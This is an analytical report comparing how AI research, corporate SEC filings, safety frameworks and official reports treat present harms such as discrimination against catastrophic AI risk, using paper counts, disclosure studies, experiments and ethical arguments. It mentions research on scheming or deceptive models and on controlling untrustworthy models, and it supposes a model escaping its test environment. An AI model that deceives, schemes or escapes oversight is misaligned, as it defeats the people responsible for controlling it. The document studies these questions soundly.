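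A local veto does not reduce the demand for computing power either. Project Blue's developer kept its site, which lies outside the city limits, and planned to cool the computers with air instead of city water. Other companies that lose a vote may build where nobody can refuse them, much as sex advertisements moved abroad and fake nudes moved to other forums. If rejected projects end up in poorer counties, the votes will have moved the pollution to people with less say.

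## What AI risk research, company filings and official reports name

Legislators rarely act on a harm until someone puts it on an agenda. Researchers have recently counted the topics that conference papers and company filings discuss. Their counts test part of the prediction that risk agendas seldom mention people with little influence. A low count alone does not prove neglect, because the document's purpose may explain it.

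### Safety papers and ethics papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to label it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. Ethics covered research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination or lost privacy. Safety covered research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A second, more detailed pass left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

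Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent, and safety overtook them in 2025. The two kinds of paper differ sharply in how much they deal with people:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities | None | 77 papers (1.8%) |
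| Method includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Method includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Evidence includes automated scores | 94% | 69% |

Silva and Oduro interpret these figures through the work of the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as representing all of humanity. They conclude that whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is.

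The gap between 11 and 78 percent is partly a result of the definitions. They place papers mainly about harm to people in ethics, along with most work on social bias in language models. The researchers also told the model not to count catastrophic risk or unspecified "harmful content" as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no harm to people.

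Silva and Oduro recognized part of this problem and added measures that do not depend on a paper's class. Of the 254 safety and ethics papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in safety terms. About 55 percent of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5 percent of all the papers. The definitions alone do not explain either result.

Reading only abstracts also lowers the counts. A paper that tests a safety filter on several dialects but leaves the result out of its abstract would not be counted as addressing race. The counts reflect what researchers choose to emphasize, which matters for agendas, but they miss some of what researchers study.

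The model's labels are a smaller worry for the main results. A model from another developer relabeled samples of the papers and almost always agreed on whether an abstract names Black communities. Agreement was lower on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the researchers judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. All four errors about naming Black communities were papers the original labels had missed, so the true number of papers that name them is probably a little above 77.

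No safety abstract named Black communities, but about 40 would have if they did so as often as ethics abstracts. However, the researchers did not record whether safety abstracts mention children, women, older people or workers. If these abstracts mention hardly anyone, the absence of Black communities is evidence that safety researchers write about models, not that they overlook Black people in particular.

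Papers on catastrophe are scarce too. Twenty-eight safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about one of the four catastrophic topics that Silva and Oduro single out: 14 on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrustworthy models and one on biological risk. Almost three-quarters of safety papers were about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Many safety researchers consider deception by AI among the gravest dangers, yet only 14 papers in six years were mainly about it, so a low paper count doesn't by itself show that a field thinks a harm unimportant. The study also left out preprints and company reports, where some of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

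Several papers in the collection found that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. These are safety researchers' own tools, but the papers were published as ethics research, so a safety team that reads only safety papers might improve a filter without learning that it flags harmless messages from Black users.

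### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, labeled each by its safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who had written papers with whom. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. With two fields of about equal size, random pairing would give roughly 50 percent.

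The divide is less complete than that figure suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had a record that mixed the two fields. Roytburg and Miller argue that a few people hold the fields together, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the share was still 53 percent, so most of this concentration would exist in any network where a few people write many papers with many partners.

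The two studies also define safety differently. Silva and Oduro compared 4,317 papers that appear in both. They agreed with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 percent of the safety labels, mostly because they count robustness and the explanation of ordinary models as reliability research. Under Roytburg and Miller's wider definition, safety was about as large as ethics over the whole period, with 2,874 papers against 2,959. The finding that safety was a small field that suddenly overtook ethics depends on Silva and Oduro's narrower definition.

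These counts support only a limited conclusion about research. Conference papers on safety seldom discuss identifiable people, but ethics papers do, and the two fields were almost the same size in 2025. The case for underweighting is stronger where the fields meet, because safety researchers build tools that harm some users and most reports of that harm come from ethics researchers. It is also stronger for race at the four large machine learning conferences, which published three-quarters of the papers but only 30 of the 254 that focused on race. Even so, as safety research grew, the number of ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, slightly faster than the number of accepted papers.

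### What companies tell investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether harms to people other than investors appear in these filings.

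Researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the three main incident databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents. They sorted both by the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For 1,901 incidents, a company responsible had filed both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company's filings never mentioned that type of risk, even in general terms.

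| Kind of harm | Incidents | Company's filings mentioned the risk type |
|---|---|---|
| System failures: false information, security flaws, unreliable software | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms: disinformation, damage to news media, concentrated power | 169 | 2% |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups, before 2024 | 141 | 15% |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups, since 2024 | 62 | 97% |

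In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google had already warned investors about "harmful content." The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, which threatened their income, but the company mentioned no such risk before or afterwards.

The materiality rule produces this result because harm to outsiders counts only when it could cost the company money. If a company that earns $60 billion a year runs software that wrongly costs 10,000 people $1,000 each, the total of $10 million is about an hour and a half of profit. Few investors would care even if the company had to repay all of it. But if a law with fixed damages, like the Illinois statute on face templates, let a million people claim $5,000 each, the possible bill would be $5 billion, a month of profit, and investors would want to know.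 How a law is written therefore affects which harms companies disclose as well as who gets compensation. Disinformation harms society as a whole, so it rarely gives any one person a claim.

Several details fit this explanation. Tesla's filings had covered the type of risk in 93 percent of its incidents before they happened, and crashes threaten its main business. Amazon's filings had covered it in 8 of 150 incidents and Apple's in 12 of 72, perhaps because no single incident is large for companies of that size. Meta's filing of October 2021 still mentioned the settlement over face templates. Its next annual report dropped that passage, which had been the only mention of privacy harm from AI, although campaigners had reported between the two filings that Meta's advertising system was still collecting data on users under 18.

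Microsoft warned of biased data as early as August 2018, but at the end of 2022 no more than 5 percent of the companies studied mentioned discrimination as an AI risk. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began to mention many kinds of AI risk at about the same time. The share that mentioned any harm from AI rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022 to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A company's own mistakes seldom prompted the change. Only 6 percent of first mentions came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. New rules in Europe and the United States arrived in the same period, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of ChatGPT.

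People who suffer discrimination can often complain or sue, which gives a company a financial reason to list it as a risk. Listing it also takes little effort. Alphabet, Google's parent company, included it in a sentence of its January 2024 annual report that listed "harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination" and several other problems. Under the researchers' method, that one word covers every later discrimination incident at the company. Of the 94 covered incidents they reread, 43 matched only a general sentence of this kind. The change from 15 to 97 percent is therefore good evidence that lawyers now see discrimination as an AI risk, but weak evidence that companies tell investors much about it.

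Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. When they warned about system failures and limitations, they often described only the harm to themselves, through lawsuits or lost revenue, while their warnings on most other subjects usually mentioned someone else who could be hurt.

The 2 percent figure depends on how finely the risks are divided. With the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, filings would have covered about 42 percent of social system harms, because a warning about chatbot errors would then count as a warning about damage to the news media. System failures would stay at 67 percent, so the ranking would be the same, but the gap would be smaller. The study also leaves out 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but the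 comparison excludes it because it was private.

The MIT repository is broader than the filings. Its first domain is discrimination and toxicity, and others cover privacy, misinformation and damage to jobs and the environment. But it sorts risks by the kind of harm, not by the victim, so Allmendinger and colleagues had to add a separate label for whether an incident hurt an individual, a group, an organization, society or nature. Even that label would not distinguish welfare claimants from shareholders, since both are groups.

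Disclosure can change companies' behavior. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The European Union asks companies to report harms to others as well as risks to themselves, a standard known as double materiality. This would help only partly with AI, because none of the ten topics in the EU's reporting standards specifically covers it. Companies are also less likely to rate harms to affected communities as important than harms to workers or consumers. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to fine companies for such harms, which would make the harms matter to investors too.

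### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI developers also write safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A typical framework names a capability, such as giving novices real help with a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

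Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that works worse for Black users or systematically disadvantages them in housing, hiring or criminal justice. They found two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale," which triggers a review of the model by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

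The narrower frameworks have a fair defense. Companies wrote them for harms they might be unable to reverse after release, whereas they can often measure and correct discrimination in a product already in use. A count of thresholds also leaves out the usage policies and published rules for model behavior that many companies have. And because the frameworks set thresholds by what a model can do, they hardly identify the victims of a catastrophe either.

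Companies' filings cover harms that could cost investors money, and most of their frameworks cover harms that could be catastrophic. Both can therefore omit moderate harms to people who cannot easily sue, such as the Turkish news outlets' loss of traffic.

### What governments asked scientists to assess

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, and a footnote lists the subjects they dropped. They wanted to focus on questions where the evidence is thinnest and to complement a new United Nations scientific panel, which has a wider scope. Roytburg and Miller accused the 2025 edition of largely neglecting bias, but the complaint fits the 2026 edition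 better.

The narrower report still identifies several groups at particular risk:

- women and girls, as the main targets of synthetic sexual images;
- children, as victims of those images and of bullying by classmates who make them;
- early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, whose employment has fallen while older colleagues' held steady or grew;
- people with mental health problems, who may use chatbots more heavily and whose delusions a chatbot might reinforce.

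About 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. Another listed risk is that poorer countries may gain much less from AI than rich ones. So the list also covers people with little political power, such as children, who cannot vote, and people in acute mental distress, who are badly placed to lobby.

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, so the people whom police or welfare offices wrongly accuse are mostly outside its scope. Restoring the chapter on bias might not have changed that, because the face recognition software that picked out Robert Williams does one task and Robodebt used arithmetic rather than AI.

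The writers are also not careful enough with one figure about victims. They report that 2.2 percent of respondents in the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That share also includes people who reported only that someone had shared or threatened to share a deepfake video. The writers also don't mention that more men than women said someone had made a deepfake video of them.

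### Who is in the room

Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. They include Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and Brazil, but not the United States. The panel advises the writers, who decide the text. Nearly all of the 33 named writers work at institutions in Europe or North America. They may come from elsewhere, but where they work affects which research they know best. Reviewers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and 30 civil society organizations, some from Africa and Asia. Judging by their names, none of the 30 is a trade union or an association of migrants, prisoners or benefit claimants.

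The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. António Guterres, the secretary-general, said that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures." *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* (Chagas, 2026), an opinion piece by a Brazilian journalist who runs a research group on AI and information, cites figures from the UN panel's preliminary report. According to the report, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

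The number of countries is only a rough guide to representation. A government with a seat does not speak for the people it mistreats. In 2017, for example, a delegate from Myanmar would hardly have spoken for the Rohingya. Other governments may do so instead, as they did when the UN Human Rights Council sent its mission to investigate.

Chagas makes a similar point about communities within countries, arguing that the Dialogue reaches organizations with the staff to take part but not the quilombolas of Rio de Janeiro state, whose communities descend from people who escaped slavery. After prosecutors suspended a building project, a false story on messaging apps blamed one of these communities, and its leader Dona Marilda had to leave home with her family for a time under state protection. Chagas offers this as an example of who is harmed when information systems fail. The account doesn't show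 that AI produced or spread the story, so it is better evidence about messaging apps than about AI. The same research found an Indigenous leader who used generative AI to understand a bill that threatened his community's rights, then checked the answer with someone he trusted. People with little political voice can therefore be harmed by restrictions on a technology as well as by its misuse.

The governments' joint report names some people with little voice, above all children, but its scope excludes most of the people governments themselves harm with simpler software. The UN panel does not fill this gap. In its preliminary report, it acknowledged that the evidence on AI's impacts is "concentrated in high-income, English-language contexts."

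The UN did invite written submissions and hold consultations before the Geneva meeting, but this favors groups that can spare someone to write. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies argues for a permanent arrangement in which assemblies of ordinary people around the world send their conclusions to the Dialogue and to the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. Governments would have to commit in advance to considering those conclusions. Otherwise, the assemblies could easily become another one-off consultation of the kind that Sheila Jasanoff and her co-authors found ineffective.

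## Catastrophic risk and present harm: attention experiments and the argument over weight

Critics of AI safety research often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Counts of papers and company filings can't test this claim because they don't show what people would have written about otherwise. An experiment can test part of it by showing some people warnings of catastrophe, then comparing their answers about present harms with those of people who didn't see the warnings.

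### What catastrophic headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

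Participants then rated AI's potential for catastrophes and present harms. In the first experiment, they rated only how capable AI was of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realized that people might answer that question with both likelihood and impact in mind, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines.

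| What participants rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Statistically significant after adjustment for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
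| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Reading about extinction made people take it somewhat more seriously and did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of which headlines they had read.

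*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true." That goes further than the evidence allows. Participants read five headlines once, while the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate one concern higher without rating another lower, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to give less to one cause to give more to another.

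Two other studies address these weaknesses. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, tested whether people can only worry about so much at once. They surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change. COVID-19 was a far stronger distraction than five headlines. But climate change was already an established concern in Britain, and people may forget harm from algorithms more easily.

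Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which message in each set was most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and which was least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst, and those about inequality also did poorly. So when Americans have to choose, messages about extinction do not seem to crowd out attention to people with little political voice, but messages about jobs and children might.

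### Money, staff and legislators' time

Public concern is only one kind of attention. Funders have limited money and legislatures have limited time, so work on catastrophic risk could displace work on present harms even if the public worries about both.

Funding figures show a large gap between AI safety and present harms. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that gave about $570 million in total for 2025 and expect to give about $1.9 billion for 2026. The 2026 total counts some grants twice, and $1 billion of it is Coefficient Giving's budget for all catastrophic risks, not only AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* reports that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged that sum over five years in October 2025 for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. At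 $100 million a year, the pledge is less than a fifth of what the safety funders gave for 2025. It does not include spending on present harms by governments, universities and legal groups such as the ACLU.

The gap does not prove displacement, because the money might never have gone to present AI harms. Most of Coefficient's funding comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and it also gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. If Coefficient spent less on AI safety, some of the money might well go to fighting malaria rather than wrongful arrests. The people who lose out from the focus on catastrophe would then be poor families in malarial countries, who have even less say in American philanthropy than the people AI harms in the United States.

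The evidence on staff is thinner. Coefficient offers founders of new AI safety organizations between $200,000 and more than $200 million, and automatically filters out applications unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a lawyer who wanted to defend people wrongly accused by welfare software could not get this money. Funding on this scale probably attracts some researchers who would otherwise have studied present harms, but nobody has measured how many. The number of ethics papers on race kept growing as safety research expanded, so any loss has not been large enough to shrink that field.

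Legislators' time is easier to study, and extinction does not seem to be the main thing competing with present harms for it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry. One hearing covered journalism and another election deepfakes, but none of the hearing titles mentioned policing or welfare. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the 18 reports that state AI committees had published. The reports emphasized benefits more than risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. In these states, people harmed by AI may be competing for attention more with hopes for economic growth than with fears of catastrophe.

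State AI laws are mostly about present harms. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted between January and July 1, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. California and New York had passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful models in 2025, and only Illinois was close to passing one. A count of laws is a rough guide to how legislators spend their time, since a single disputed bill can take months. California's legislature, for example, spent much of 2024 on a catastrophic-risk bill that the governor then vetoed.

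Broad protection against discrimination by algorithms nearly collapsed in the same period, but talk of extinction is an unlikely cause. Businesses had lobbied hard against Colorado's law, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome." His order exempted laws on child safety, but not laws protecting job applicants rejected by software. State legislatures then passed many child safety laws.

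### The case for present harms and the case for catastrophe

Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who ran the *Gender Shades* study of face software, are among the best-known critics of the focus on extinction risk from AI. Gebru has called it a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Buolamwini argues in her book *Unmasking AI* that putting hypothetical extinction ahead of existing harms diverts money and lawmakers' attention from people suffering now. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote in 2024 that AI developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalized groups.

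Some scholars add that the people who put extinction risk first mostly live in rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes one of its authors, who had earlier described that outlook as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering." The article accepts that extinction risk deserves some attention but objects to ranking it first.

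In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction claim into steps. Critics think that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The researchers found little evidence for most of these steps. ChatGPT's success, for example, is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Internet searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown.

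One member of this team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, but the laws and search figures are public. A more serious problem is that the four steps leave out grants and careers, which Roytburg and Miller include when they describe the same argument. A critic could also accept that attention to present harms was steady and still think it would otherwise have grown faster.

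People who put catastrophe first can share the critics' concern for those with little voice. Extinction would also kill the Rohingya in the refugee camps and the families whom Dutch officials falsely accused, and future people have no vote. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that so many people could live in the future that even a slight improvement in their prospects can outweigh most of what anyone could do for people alive today. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, a trillion trillion. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth a trillion lives.

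The idea of giving a voice to people who lack one only partly supports this conclusion. Some future people will exist whatever we do, and they would suffer if AI left them a ruined or tyrannical world. They are much like today's children, who are harmed by decisions they had no part in. But if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms them. Most of the 10²⁴ lives belong in this second, more doubtful category.

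Future people also cannot correct those who speak for them. Kimberlee Williams, whom police jailed for frauds in a state she had never visited, could tell her lawyers if they misunderstood what she wanted, but someone born in 2200 cannot tell a foundation that it funded the wrong research. Although future people have no vote, they do have powerful advocates, because their self-appointed representatives have plenty of money and access.

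### Eight million expected deaths

The argument for giving weight to catastrophic risk can be made by counting only people now alive. If AI has a 0.1 percent chance of killing all eight billion of them, the expected number of deaths is eight million, although the actual number would be either zero or eight billion. Eight million is 800 times the UN mission's estimate of up to 10,000 deaths in Rakhine, the gravest harm connected with any of the technologies discussed so far. Facebook was responsible for only part of that harm.

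Many experts would call 0.1 percent low. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the chance of catastrophic harm from many AI risks. Their average was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as those that could help someone cause mass harm, and 12.8 percent for false or misleading information. Few people expect false information to kill everyone, so these experts must have had catastrophes far smaller than extinction in mind. Their percentages therefore shouldn't be used in the calculation above.

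The good an extra dollar does also depends on how much it reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill treated 0.1 percent as a cautious estimate of the risk this century, which amounts to eight million expected deaths among people now alive. They guessed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending could prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. A 1 percent cut would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points and save 80,000 expected lives among people now alive, at $12,500 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so on these numbers a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy nets. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent, AI safety spending would save a life for $1,250, less than nets cost. The case for putting extinction first therefore depends heavily on counting future people or on a probability well above 0.1 percent.

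A critic who still ranks present harms above extinction has to reject the estimated probability of extinction, the value of extra attention to it, or the practice of adding up harms across people.

Someone who rejects the probability would have to put the chance of extinction at about one in 800,000 to bring the expected deaths down to 10,000. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of one of the two main arguments for extinction risk, that AI systems will seek power. But doubting an argument does not make its conclusion nearly impossible. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the argument fails, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 percent, should still put it at 0.05 percent or more, which is at least four million expected deaths.

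Some skeptics refuse to estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of people's reasoning about AI risk, argue that extinction scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms, so any estimate is speculation. This argument has some force, because if people accepted every guess, the most extreme imagined disaster would always take priority. Two other speakers think that general intelligence needs major breakthroughs and may be centuries away, a view that is harder to maintain after the rapid progress of 2026.

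Anyone who denies that extra attention to catastrophic risk is valuable has to argue that it wouldn't lower the risk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* criticizes, called narratives of extinction fearmongering. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it also argued that such talk encourages countries to race to develop AI. If so, more talk could raise the risk, and a higher probability of catastrophe would be a reason to keep quiet. Attention has reduced present harms in some cases, such as Detroit's cut in face searches, but its effect is less clear in others, such as the federal ban on fake sexual images.

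Finally, a critic can deny that small risks to many people add up to something worse than a grave wrong to one person. The philosopher John Taurek questioned in 1977 whether numbers should count in this way. On this view, we should compare people's complaints one at a time. Williams has already spent six months in jail, while everyone else faces a 0.1 percent chance of death. Many people would choose that risk over six months in jail, so her complaint is stronger than any other individual's. However, if the catastrophe happened, everyone who died would have a stronger complaint than hers. The answer depends on whether we compare people's risks beforehand or their losses afterwards, and philosophers have not settled which to compare.

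### Four yardsticks for underweighting

Whether discussions of AI risk underweight a harm depends on the yardstick, and four common ones give different answers.

| Yardstick | Verdict on present harms | Verdict on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded harm | Underweighted, since they make up all the recorded harm but get a minority of philanthropic money | Overweighted, since AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on this scale |
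| Expected harm | Underweighted only where money does a lot of good, such as cheap fixes that protect many people | Underweighted, unless the probability is tiny or extra work has little effect |
| Priority to the worst off | Underweighted for people such as the Rohingya, much less so for authors or celebrities | Also deserves weight, because the worst off would die too |
| Rights that may not be traded | Underweighted wherever officials or companies keep violating rights | Underweighted if building dangerous AI exposes people to death without their consent |

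The share of recorded harm is the easiest measure to calculate, but it is the least suited to people with little voice, because their injuries often go unrecorded. It would have given the Robodebt victims little weight in 2016, before inquiries and courts had examined the scheme. It also gives no weight to disasters that have not yet happened, which would make it a poor rule for nuclear power or pandemics.

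Comparing expected harm avoids that mistake but can mean neglecting a few badly injured people. Suppose the same $10 million could either spare 100 people a wrongful arrest or save a million people $50 each. If a wrongful arrest costs a victim $300,000, which is what Detroit paid Robert Williams, the first option is worth $30 million and the second $50 million. The calculation favors the second option, although each person it helps would otherwise lose only $50.

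Priority to the worst off gives more weight to a benefit when it goes to someone whose life is going badly, so it would probably reverse that choice. It gives less support to critics of extinction research. A 0.1 percent chance that the poorest tenth of humanity, 800 million people, all die amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, even if we ignore everyone else. The principle may also direct attention away from AI altogether, since malaria and hunger kill many of the world's poorest people and are often cheaper to prevent.

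Rights work differently because they forbid some trade-offs. A police chief may not justify a wrongful arrest by saying that face recognition saves money elsewhere, and on this view no calculation of extinction risk would justify it either. This is the critics' strongest argument. But rights mostly limit what officials and companies may do, and offer much less guidance on which problem a researcher should study or a donor should fund. A rights-based critic can also object to AI companies that impose even a small risk of death on eight billion people without their consent.

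The share of recorded harm is the only yardstick that fully supports the critics. The others still support many of their complaints, especially about people whom governments wrongly accuse. But they support the claim that work on catastrophe deserves little attention only if catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### Rules that could serve both concerns

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a firm boundary between catastrophic and other risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms could make other threats to humanity worse. If convincing fakes teach people to distrust official warnings, a government might struggle more to contain a pandemic. The fields' methods also overlap. Roytburg and Miller note that both study how to see inside opaque models and how people can supervise complex systems.

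Incident reporting is a practical example. California and New York now require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to regulators, according to Brennen. A similar duty for police and welfare offices would have created records of false matches that lawyers and reporters now have to uncover. One agency could investigate both kinds of incident, and routine reports of small failures might help it notice a dangerous one early. It would still have to decide which reports to read first, because the thousands of false matches that the FTC reported at Rite Aid alone could bury a single warning about a model that escaped its test environment.

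Liability laws, which make companies pay for the harm they cause, also appeal to both sides. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on extinction risk, includes them among his priorities, according to Manifund. People harmed by AI want them too, and the Illinois face-template case showed that fixed damages can get money to people who could not have proved a loss.

Liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. It therefore has little reason to spend more than $10 million on prevention. Mandatory insurance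 or extra damages for smaller accidents of the same kind could reduce the problem.

Other choices favor one concern over the other. Swoboda and his colleagues point out that removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. Keeping instructions for biological weapons out of a chatbot does nothing for a welfare claimant, and a law that covers only the largest models leaves out police face recognition. California's governor made a similar point when he vetoed such a bill in 2024, saying that smaller, specialized models could prove just as disruptive as the ones it covered.
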